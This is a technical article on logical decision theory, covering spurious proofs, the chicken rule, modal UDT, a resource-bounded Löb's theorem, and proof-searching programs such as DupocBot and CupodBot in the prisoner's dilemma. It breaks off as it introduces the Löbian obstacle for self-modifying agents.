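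People have no trouble taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows they will take it may still have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I would have to be blind to take the 5". Such ideas do no harm, because the person takes the 10 anyway. A formal agent can instead take the 5 and have absurd beliefs about the 10.

One remedy is for the agent to ignore its own code and treat its action as an input to the world. This works in the 5-and-10 problem, because U's code alone shows that the 10 is better. But in Newcomb's problem, U also runs A to predict the choice. The agent would have to recognize both runs as its action, and the remedy includes no method for doing so.

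### Adding a little randomness

An obvious proposal is to keep the agent from ever being certain what it will do. Certainty also causes trouble for agents that use probabilities. They usually evaluate an action by averaging over the cases in which they take it. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, it gives those cases zero probability, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Making an agent uncertain about its own action doesn't guarantee that it will choose for good reasons. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do badly anywhere, so the agent expects disaster if it goes right, whatever lies in that direction. The probabilities are well defined because the agent isn't certain to go left, but they give it a bad reason to do so.

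A stronger version makes the agent take the other action occasionally. Gurkenglas, a commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, proposed this with an infinitely small probability, but 1% is enough to illustrate it. Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem believed the 10 was worth nothing, and so took the 5 with probability 99%. It would expect 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 dollars on average but get 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05. The belief would be false, so a sound S would not prove it.

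This works for a single agent in a simple world. If the world contains several copies of the agent, one has to decide whether they all use the same random numbers.

In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once for the predictor and once for the payout. If both runs use the same random number, they always make the same choice, so the agent still takes only the closed box. But whoever writes the world program must give the predictor's copy the same random number as the agent, and so tells the agent in advance which parts of the world depend on its choice, which it was supposed to work out for itself.

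If the two runs use independent random numbers, the agent learns to prefer taking both boxes. Suppose each run takes only the closed box with probability 99%. The closed box then holds its million with probability 99%, whatever the second run does, so taking only that box is worth 990,000 on average and taking both is worth 991,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 at any other probability too. Once each run takes both boxes with probability 99%, the closed box is full only 1% of the time, and the agent's average winnings fall from 990,010 to 10,990.

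Garrabrant remarks that a true source of randomness effectively turns the agent into a causal decision theorist, who considers only what an action causes. Some philosophers defend taking both boxes on those grounds. But Slepnev designed his agent to take only the closed box, and independent randomness would keep it from doing so.

A self-fulfilling belief can also persist despite independent randomness. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent and an identical twin each choose between 5 and 10 dollars, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Garrabrant argues that the agent may still accept a proof that its twin takes the 5, even if it dismisses every proof about its own action because there is always some chance it will act otherwise. Gurkenglas replied that the twin randomises too, so S cannot prove what the twin will do.

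That blocks the proof, but a belief can still make itself true. Suppose each agent expects the other to take the 5 with probability 99%. Taking the 5 is then worth 4.95 on average and taking the 10 only 0.10, so both prefer the 5 and the expectation comes true. If both had expected the 10, they would have earned almost twice as much.

Random actions can also teach an agent the wrong lesson when others can predict its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or treats it as an accident. But if the applicant learned from this that stealing pays and began to steal on purpose, the interviewer would foresee that and not hire the applicant.

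Randomness helps only if the agent cannot predict when it will act at random. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest a rule that an agent takes a different action if it becomes too sure which one it will take. Garrabrant points out that an agent hardly needs the randomness if it follows the chicken rule, a similar rule for proofs.

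## Agents that keep their own action unprovable

A spurious proof works because S can prove that the agent will not take some action. In 2011 Slepnev and Nesov described an agent that prevents this. If S proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent immediately takes it, so a sound S can never prove such a statement. Nesov had stated this *chicken rule* earlier that year: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

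### The agent and its world

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the rule to Newcomb's problem, written as a program:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

Action 1 is taking only the closed box, and action 2 is taking both. The agent has a provability oracle, an idealised device that says whether S proves a given statement. A halting oracle can serve as one, because a program that searches all proofs in S for a proof of some statement halts exactly when S proves it. The agent has three steps:

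1. If S proves "A() is not a" for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A()=a then U()=u". If no such number exists for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev's earlier agent searched only proofs up to a length limit, which its designer had to pick and could not derive from U. The oracle covers proofs of every length, so the new agent needs no limit.

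Two lemmas show that this agent takes only the closed box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000". Both follow from the code of U, and the only fact about A they require is that both calls to it return the same value.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "if A()=1 then U()=42". Together with Lemma 1, this would mean that U() is both 42 and 1,000,000 if A() is 1, so S would prove "A() is not 1". The agent would then return 1 in its first step, or return 2 if S had excluded that action as well. Either way, it would take an action that S had proved it would not take, which cannot happen if S is sound.

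The agent therefore gets past step 1, finds exactly one utility for each action, and returns 1. It never applies the chicken rule, but Lemma 2 depends on the rule being in the code.

### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev originally concluded in the post that a violation of Lemma 2 would make S inconsistent. A reader, Misha, pointed out that it would only make S unsound, and other readers worked out where the difference matters.

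Suppose the agent checks action 1 first in step 1. If S proved "A() is not 1", S could also prove that this proof exists. S could then prove from the agent's code that A() is 1, which would make S inconsistent. The consistency of S is therefore enough to rule out such a proof for the action that the agent checks first.

Action 2 is different because S could prove the false statement "A() is not 2" and still be consistent. If S proved "A() is not 2", the agent would return 2 only if S did not also prove "A() is not 1". An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that "A() is not 1" has no proof in S would amount to proving that S is consistent, which S cannot do.

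An unsound theory can cost the agent nearly all the money, even if the theory is consistent. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". S is consistent but unsound. It proves that it proves everything, including "A() is not 1". It therefore proves that the agent applies the chicken rule to action 1 and returns 1, which implies "A() is not 2". But S is consistent and does not actually prove "A() is not 1", so the real agent moves on to action 2, finds the proof of "A() is not 2", and returns 2, getting 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

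Lemma 2 assumes that S together with the axiom "S is consistent" is consistent. This is slightly stronger than assuming that S is consistent, but every sound system meets the condition.

### A fixed action that S does not prove

If S is sound, "A()=1" is true, but S does not prove it. If S did, S would also prove "A() is not 2", and the agent would return 2.

When an ordinary program halts, S can check the record of its run line by line. This agent's record also contains the oracle's answers. S can confirm every "yes", because a proof exists, but it cannot confirm a "no", because that would again mean proving its own consistency.

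A stronger system can easily prove what the agent will do. If S is Peano arithmetic, set theory proves "A()=1", because it proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. If the agent used set theory as S instead, it would still take only the closed box, but set theory would no longer prove that it does.

Nobody has to tell the agent which parts of U depend on its choice. If someone rewrites U so that the calls to A are hard to recognise, the agent still returns 1 as long as S proves that the new program is equivalent to the old one. The proof also carries over to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Slepnev limits his claim to what he calls "fair" problems, in which utility depends only on the agent's action and S can prove how. A world that rewards agents for having particular source code is not fair, and for any agent, one can write such a world that defeats it.

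### Why the agent does not simply ignore excluded actions

Taking an action because S has proved that the agent won't take it seems perverse. One reader suggested a milder rule, in which the agent ignores any action that S rules out and chooses the best of the rest. A reply called this fatalism, because the agent would do whatever S proved it would do.

With two actions, the milder rule needs a default in case S excludes both. Suppose the default is action 2. If S proves "A() is not 1", the agent returns 2, either because action 2 is the only one left or because it is the default. S can prove this implication from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem S proves "A() is not 1". The agent therefore returns 2, which means it takes both boxes. The argument doesn't use U, so the agent would return 2 in any other world too.

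The same reasoning applies however an agent chooses. If S can prove that the agent won't take a certain action whenever S proves that it won't, then S does prove that it won't, and the agent never takes that action, even if it is by far the best.

### The order in which an agent tries utilities

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studied agents that have no chicken rule but know the order of their own search. For each action a, such an agent asks the oracle about a list of possible utilities, one at a time, and records the first u for which S proves "if A()=a then U()=u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, choosing the later-numbered action in a tie.

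Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true utility of each action and the first utility on each list. S always proves the true utility, so the agent records something else only if S also proves a different value for the same action. S then proves that the agent does not take the action, and so proves every claim about what would follow from taking it. The agent therefore gets a "yes" when it asks about the first utility on the list, and records that utility.

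In Newcomb's problem the boxes could conceivably hold four totals: 0, 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. Three ways to start the lists give these results:

| First utility tried for one box | First utility tried for both boxes | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | both boxes |
| 1,000 | 0 | one box |
| 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | one box |

In the first row, suppose S proves that the agent does not take one box. The agent then records 0 for one box. It records 1,000 for both boxes, because that is the true utility and the first on the list, so it takes both. S can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent does not take one box.

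In the second row, the agent makes the right choice for the wrong reason. If S proved that the agent won't take both boxes, the agent would record 0 for taking both and at least 1,000 for taking one, so it would take one. By Löb's theorem, S does prove this. If the two payoffs were swapped, the same argument would still lead the agent to take one box, even though taking both would then be better.

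In the third row, an excluded action gets a recorded utility of 1,001,000, the highest possible. If S excluded one action, the agent would take it, and if S excluded both, the agent would still take one of them. Either case would make S unsound, so S excludes neither. The agent therefore records the true utilities and chooses correctly.

With two actions and no ties, the agent picks the worse action exactly when the first utility on the better action's list is lower than both the worse action's true utility and the first utility on the worse action's list. With more actions, one can find the agent's choice in a single pass by applying this test to the first two, comparing the winner with the third, and so on.

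A designer who does not know the true utilities in advance wants an order that works whatever they are. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only such order starts every list with the highest possible utility, or with a made-up infinite one if there is no highest. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, since the agent would take any action that S excluded. If a list starts lower, some other action may look good enough for Löb's theorem to exclude the best one.

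The proof does not cover a small exception. It requires a possible utility higher than the one that makes the other action look good, and a finite list might not contain one. In Newcomb's problem, starting one box at 1,001,000 and both boxes at 1,000,000 would also work for every assignment of the four totals. Starting either list below 1,000,000 would not.

### What the rule costs the agent

Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Without the rule, the agent could learn from a sound S what it was about to do, which would be useful for planning ahead. He takes his theorem as some evidence that agents that know every consequence of their beliefs cannot avoid this sabotage, and so as a reason to study agents that don't know every consequence.

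However, the chicken rule only blocks self-knowledge that comes from proofs in S. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only just before choosing it, so brain scans reveal that it will choose 5. The chicken rule doesn't stop an observer from reading the scans. But if the agent also sees the scans and reasons from them, it can prove that it will not take the 10, and the rule then requires it to take the 10, which would make the scans wrong. Such an agent can follow the rule only if it cannot see reliable evidence of its choice, which is the same restriction that the diagonal argument places on predictors.

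Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule if it could rewrite itself. It has some reason to, since the rule never triggers if S is sound. But S cannot prove that the rule never triggers, and deleting it can leave the agent worse off.

Suppose an agent may replace itself with the agent in the first row of the table before it faces Newcomb's problem. S proves that the replacement would take both boxes and earn 1,000. S cannot prove that the original would earn 1,000,000, because it cannot prove what the original would do. An agent that considers only options with a provable utility would therefore delete the rule and earn 999,000 less. Slepnev's agent would give up instead, because it needs a proof of every option's utility.

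### An action judged only by cases that never occur

Fallenstein found a problem in which an agent of this kind prefers a mediocre action to the best one. The original version ranks three outcomes from best to worst, and numbers make it easier to follow:

- Action 2 always yields 5.
- Action 1 yields 10, unless S proves "A() is not 1", in which case it yields 0.

An agent that trusts S should take action 1. If S proved that the agent would not take action 1, the agent would not take it, so no agent that takes action 1 gets 0. A program that simply returns 1 gets 10.

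The agent with the chicken rule takes action 2. Let X be the statement "if A()=1, then S proves that A() is not 1". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S proves X.
2. Then S proves "if A()=1 then U()=0", because action 1 yields 0 whenever S excludes it. S also proves "if A()=2 then U()=5".
3. If S excludes neither action, the agent finds only these two utilities and returns 2.
4. So the agent can return 1 only by applying the chicken rule to action 1, which requires a proof that A() is not 1. This is what X says.
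5. S can verify steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem S proves X.

S therefore proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent settles for 5. The chicken rule ensures that S proves exactly one utility for each action, but the utility proved for action 1 is wrong as a basis for choosing.

We can explain this using *models* of S, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms of S are true. S proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of S. If S is Peano arithmetic, the ordinary natural numbers are one model. Other models also contain infinitely large "numbers", some of which can count as codes of proofs even though they correspond to no proof that anyone could write down. In some models, "S is inconsistent" is true because one of these numbers counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction in S.

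To evaluate action 1, the agent in effect looks at all the models in which it takes action 1. The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist, but in each of them the agent takes action 1 only because the model contains a "proof" that it will not. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because U has the same value whatever the reason for the choice. In Fallenstein's problem, U is 0 for action 1 in exactly these models, which are the only ones the agent considers.

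The payoff depends on what S proves about the agent and not just on the action, so one could object that the problem is unfair. But every agent that actually takes action 1 gets 10, which makes the objection weaker than it would be against a world that rewards particular source code. If the agent reasons in a stronger system that proves "if S proves that A() is not 1, then A() is not 1", it can prove that action 1 yields 10, and it takes that action. But one can then rewrite U so that the payoff depends on what the stronger system proves, and the agent fails again.

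### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

The same strange models also cause problems between agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Two identical agents with the chicken rule cooperate, because S proves that they make the same choice, and each gets more if both cooperate than if both defect.

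In a variant that differs only in the order of the checks in step 1, the first agent checks cooperation before defection, and the second checks defection before cooperation. If S is sound, no check succeeds, so both agents move on to step 2 whatever the order. One might therefore expect them to still cooperate.

They do not, because the order in which they check actions affects what S can prove about them. In a model where S is inconsistent, every statement counts as provable, so each agent takes the first action it checks. The first agent cooperates and gets 0, and the second defects and gets 3. Whatever S proves must hold in this model too, so 0 is the only utility S could prove for the first agent's cooperation. Any utility it proves for that agent's defection is 1 or 3, so the agent either defects or gives up for lack of a proof. For the second agent, S could prove only a utility of 3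 for defection and at most 2 for cooperation, so that agent also defects or gives up.

Agents could avoid this by agreeing on an order in advance. If each agent searches all theorems of S in some sequence and acts on the first one that excludes an action, the difficulty remains, because the two sequences might differ. Any such agent must do something in the models where everything is provable, and S cannot rule these models out.

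### Lower bounds and a deadline

Karl's rule, from *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, uses neither the oracle nor the chicken rule. The agent spends a fixed time t listing theorems of the form "if A()=a then U() is at least u", where u is a rational number. It then takes the action with the highest u it has found.

Lower bounds make spurious proofs harmless. A theorem that sets the bound for an action too low does not matter, because any higher bound for the same action replaces it. A theorem that sets the bound too high would lead the agent to take the action and receive less than the bound, which cannot happen if S is sound. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000. The action the agent takes must then have a bound of at least 1,000,000, and since that bound is true, the action must be taking one box.

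The argument fails for Nesov's version, in which the agent also uses upper bounds and acts once the actions' ranges of utility no longer overlap. Karl replied that S might quickly prove "A() is not 1". The agent could then derive that taking one box yields between 0 and 0 and that taking both yields between 1,000 and 1,000. These ranges do not overlap, so the agent takes both boxes, and every theorem it used is true. Only taking the action would show that an upper bound is false, and the bound keeps the agent from taking it. Adding the chicken rule fixes Nesov's version.

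Karl's own rule still has a deadline that someone must choose. If t is too short, the agent may miss the natural proof and has no way of noticing. It is tempting to remove the deadline by giving the agent a powerful enough oracle to examine all theorems at once, and letting it give up if there is no highest bound. Löb's theorem defeats this version:

1. Suppose S proves that the agent gives up.
2. Then S proves that the agent takes no action, and so proves every lower bound for every action.
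3. There is no highest bound, so the agent gives up.
4. S can verify this, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent gives up, and it does.

With a deadline the agent sees only finitely many bounds, and one of them is always the highest.

### Agents without an explicit chicken rule

A later family of agents, called *modal updateless decision theory*, builds the rule into the order of the search. The agent has finitely many actions and outcomes. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions one by one, using the oracle to check whether S proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which S proves this. If there is none, it repeats the search with the next-best outcome. If the search fails for every outcome, it takes a default action.

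If S proved that the agent would not take some action, S would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take that action, unless it had already found a proof that another action leads to the best outcome. So either S does not rule out any action, or the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

The second possibility occurs even in simple worlds. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to calculate what such an agent does by translating programs into formulas with the symbol □, for "S proves". Take the world that returns 10 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise, and an agent that first asks whether S proves "if A()=1 then U()=10". Let p stand for "A()=1" and q for "U()=10". The code of the two programs gives two equivalences:

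- p ↔ □(p → q), because the agent returns 1 exactly when S proves that doing so yields 10.
- q ↔ p, because the world returns 10 exactly when the agent returns 1.

S proves that q and p are equivalent, so p is equivalent to □(p → p). S proves every tautology, including p → p, so p is true and the agent returns 1.

S can carry out this calculation too, so it proves that the agent returns 1. S therefore also proves the spurious statement "if A()=2 then U()=10", but the agent has already made the right choice. Keeping the action unprovable is one way to avoid being misled by spurious proofs, but an agent that starts with the best outcome does not always need to do this.

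After this translation, a program can determine whether any formula of this kind is true, as long as p, q and the other letters stand only for actions and outcomes that the formulas themselves define. The program can therefore work out what these agents do without an oracle.

How well the agent chooses depends on S. Suppose action 1 pays more if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 pays more if it is not. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic cannot prove what either action leads to, so it takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. Fallenstein proved that for every problem in which the outcome provably depends only on the action, adding some true axiom to S makes the agent choose the best action. In the original proof, the axiom gives the agent the answer by listing which action leads to which outcome. A strong enough statement of consistency also works, and it is less contrived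 because it does not mention the actions. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a condition that is easier to interpret. The agent does at least as well as any rival of the same general kind if its system can prove what the rival would do and get in the same problem.

No single choice of S works for all problems. For any agent of this kind, there is a world that runs a copy of the agent and rewards only actions that differ from the copy's. The outcome depends only on the action, and a program that always returns the right number does well. The agent itself always matches its copy, so it never gets the reward. A version with a stronger system can predict the first agent's action and choose a different one, but it fails in the world that contains a copy of the stronger version.

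## Self-prediction with proofs of limited length

A provability oracle covers proofs of every length, but a real program must stop searching at some point and act. Löb's theorem guarantees that certain proofs exist without bounding their length. It affects a real program only if some of these proofs are short enough for the program to find.

### A version of Löb's theorem with lengths

□ₖP means "S proves P in at most k characters". Even if S proves □ₖP → P for some number k, it may not prove P. For example, suppose P is 0 = 1 and k is a million. If S is consistent, no text of up to a million characters is a proof of 0 = 1, and a proof in S can confirm this by checking every such text. S therefore proves that □ₖP is false, and so proves □ₖP → P, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

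This check must start again for every new k. A single proof that covered all k would prove that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, therefore works with a statement P(k) about a variable number k. The theorem says:

- Suppose S proves, in one proof that covers every large enough k, that □ₖP(k) → P(k).
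- Then S also proves, in one proof that covers every large enough k, that P(k) is true.

A proof that covers all these numbers has a fixed length. Proving P(k) for a particular k only requires inserting the digits of k, and a trillion has only 13 digits. For large k, the resulting proof is far shorter than k characters, so a search through proofs of up to k characters finds it.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a form of the theorem that assumes S can express every computable function, proofs may use abbreviations, and writing the number k takes only about log k characters. It also assumes that if S proves a statement in n characters, then S can prove, in at most some constant times n characters, that this proof exists.

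The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. Let g be a limit much smaller than k, such as (log k)², and let L(k) be the sentence "if L(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then P(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g characters. S can prove that this proof exists, and the two proofs together give a proof of P(k).
2. Since g is so small, the proof of P(k) has at most k characters if k is large. By assumption, P(k) is then true.
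3. Steps 1 and 2 establish what L(k) asserts, so S proves L(k) for all large k in a single proof.
4. Inserting the digits of a particular k into that proof adds only a multiple of log k characters. For large k the result fits within g, so L(k) has a proof of at most g characters, and P(k) follows.

### DupocBot against a copy of itself

Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to a prisoner's dilemma in which each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. Suppose again that each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works like this:

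```
def DupocBot_k(opponent):
    me = GetSelf()
    for text in all_texts(max_length=k):
        if is_proof(text, opponent, me, "opponent cooperates with me"):
            return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If the opponent is an exact copy of DupocBot, both produce the same output. DupocBot is therefore searching for a proof about its own output, and it cooperates only if it finds one.

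The search can succeed, although many people expect it to fail. To prove that the copy cooperates, the program would seem to need a proof that the copy finds a proof that its own opponent finds a proof, and so on forever, which no finite text could contain. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect.

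Both copies cooperate if k is large. Let P(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so P(k) is true. A single proof in S, based on the program's code, establishes this implication for all k. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that, for large k, P(k) has a proof short enough for the search to find.

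The proof avoids the regress because it uses only the general fact that a short enough proof would make the program cooperate, and does not repeat the program's search. The sentence L(k) is also finite, even though it refers to itself.

The outcome changes when k is small. No proof of cooperation fits into 10 characters, so two copies of DupocBot(10) both defect, and DupocBot(10) defects even against a program that always cooperates. Checking every text of up to 10 characters gives a proof in S that the two copies defect, but that proof is much too long for the programs to find.

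Running the search as written would be infeasible for large k, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first.

### The mirror image

CupodBot(k), or "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that the opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. It looks more generous than DupocBot, and if S is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But for large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. The argument is the same as for DupocBot with cooperation and defection swapped, since a short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect.

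CupodBot also needs a large k to avoid being exploited. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot(10) finds no proof of defection within its 10-character limit, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

DupocBot needs no such protection, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, whatever k is, provided that S is sound. For large k, two copies therefore form a *program equilibrium*, which means that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004. A replacement that cooperates against DupocBot gets at most 2, and one that defects gets 1.

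### Exact copies and different programs

A simpler way to reach such an equilibrium is for a program to compare the opponent's source code with its own, cooperating if the two match and defecting otherwise. This requires no prediction. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each proposed it in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula. Because their source code differs, the two versions would defect against each other.

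Programs that search for proofs do not have this problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic has a proof, of any length, that the opponent cooperates. Suppose two differently written FairBots play each other, and let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so S proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, S then proves "A and B", so both cooperate.

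The argument doesn't depend on the programs being alike, so they may even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include enough of the reasoning above.

FairBot needs an oracle because its unlimited proof search might never end. DupocBot always halts, but it works only if k, its limit on proof length, is large enough.

### Programs that prove what would follow

DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC searches for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate for large k, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. A short proof that both cooperate would establish the conditional for each copy and lead both to cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies.

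CIMCIC also has something like the chicken rule. A short proof that CIMCIC won't cooperate would make the conditional true, and CIMCIC would then cooperate.

DIMCID has the opposite design. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that, for large k, DIMCID defects against a program that always cooperates, correcting Critch and colleagues' statement that it cooperates. The search finds a spurious proof like the one in the 5-and-10 problem, in which the conditional holds because DIMCID does not cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for every opponent, so DIMCID defects against any opponent if k is large enough.

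### A concrete system, checked by computer

Critch's theorem covers any system that meets its assumptions about length. Duclaux and colleagues instead define one particular S and prove the properties they need. Their S is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

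They show that if a proof has n symbols, the length needed to prove that it exists is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is much weaker than assuming that the length grows in proportion to n, but it is enough because the argument only applies the bound to proofs whose length is a power of log k.

The bound may still allow a very high threshold for k. If those proofs had (log₂ k)² symbols, raising their length to the 16th power would give (log₂ k)³², which drops below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The proofs a program needs could be far shorter than the bound allows.

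Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of which establish the bound on proofs about proofs.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The programs' apparent symmetry suggests that they take opposite actions, but it doesn't settle the question because the actions also appear inside the proofs. If S represented cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about one action could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

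In the S of Duclaux and colleagues, one can exchange the two action symbols throughout any proof and get another valid proof of the same length. They also arrange the names of programs within S so that this exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot. The outcome then follows for every k:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot".
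2. Exchanging the actions turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although S had proved that it cooperates. This cannot happen if S is sound.
4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

The statements both programs were searching for are true, but S can prove them only in more than k symbols. The result depends on the symmetry of this particular S, so it does not settle the conjecture for systems that treat the two actions differently.

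### The cost of proving that a search fails

A proof that a search fails can be longer than any proof the search checks. A version of the contrary agent with a limit on proof length looks for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If S is sound, the search fails, because finding a proof would make the agent cooperate. The agent therefore defects, but S cannot prove this in k symbols or fewer.

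This leaves some outcomes open. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within its own limit of k symbols that the program will cooperate, which requires a proof that the program's search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough. Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs they study depend on questions of this kind.

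All these questions are related to a problem about consistency. For any number n, S can prove that none of its proofs with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, since only finitely many texts need checking. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this in S takes at least nᵋ symbols for some fixed positive ε, but it appears to be unknown whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot found the proof it needs in the example above, about n symbols would be enough for n close to k.

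The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot must prove that one of the opponent's searches fails. With an oracle, PrudentBot can make this check in a stronger system (Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent), and two copies then cooperate. If both checks use the same S and limit k, it is an open question whether two copies cooperate or defect.

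### Players who cannot settle on an equilibrium

A player can also fail to reach a decision for reasons that have little to do with proof length. Hu and Kaneko (2014), in *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation*, consider two players who each try to prove which of their own strategies are possible decisions. A possible decision must be a best response to everything the other player might choose. To predict the other's choice, each player assumes that the other reasons by the same rule, which includes predicting the first player. Hu and Kaneko express the resulting endless sequence of beliefs with a single logical operator, so proofs remain finite.

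Whether the players succeed depends on the game's Nash equilibria. The equilibria are *interchangeable* if pairing one player's strategy from any equilibrium with the other player's from any other always gives an equilibrium. When they are interchangeable, each player can prove, for every strategy, either that it is a possible decision or that it is not. If a game has no equilibrium in which the players choose without randomising, they can prove that no strategy is a possible decision.

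Suppose instead that two people choose between a concert and a film. Both get 0 if they go to different places. If they both go to the concert, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If they both go to the film, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. Going to the concert together and going to the film together are both equilibria, but going separately is not. Neither person can prove or refute that the concert is a possible decision, and the same is true of the film. Their beliefs are consistent with the concert being the only possible decision for both, and also with the film being the only one.

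Some games are only partly unsettled. Suppose both players get 1 unless both choose their second strategy, in which case both get 0. Each player can then prove that its first strategy is a possible decision, but can neither prove nor disprove that its second strategy is one.

Hu and Kaneko compare their result with Gödel's theorem but trace it to a conflict in the players' payoffs. Although the players' reasoning is self-referential, the same endless sequence of beliefs causes no difficulty when equilibria are interchangeable. In the concert example, adding one statement about which equilibrium to expect would settle the question, whereas adding an axiom to S leaves other statements unprovable. The players could agree on an equilibrium by talking beforehand, but Hu and Kaneko point out that a player who cannot reach a decision may not notice that the question has no answer.

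Two outcomes also seem consistent when DupocBot plays a copy of itself: both cooperate or both defect. But DupocBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defect otherwise. For large k, Löb's theorem shows that both copies find such a proof, so both cooperate. Hu and Kaneko's players have no rule under which proving that a strategy is their decision makes it their decision.

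## Why an agent cannot prove that its future reasoning is sound

DupocBot needs a proof of only one statement about its own output, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. An agent that delegates a decision to a successor has to rely on every conclusion the successor might reach, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving that those conclusions will be true. The successor may be a new program, a rewritten version of the agent, or the same agent tomorrow.

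### What an agent must prove before it delegates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agents have a goal G and take an action only after proving in S that the action leads to G. Building a successor is an action, so it needs such a proof too. A design *tiles* if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

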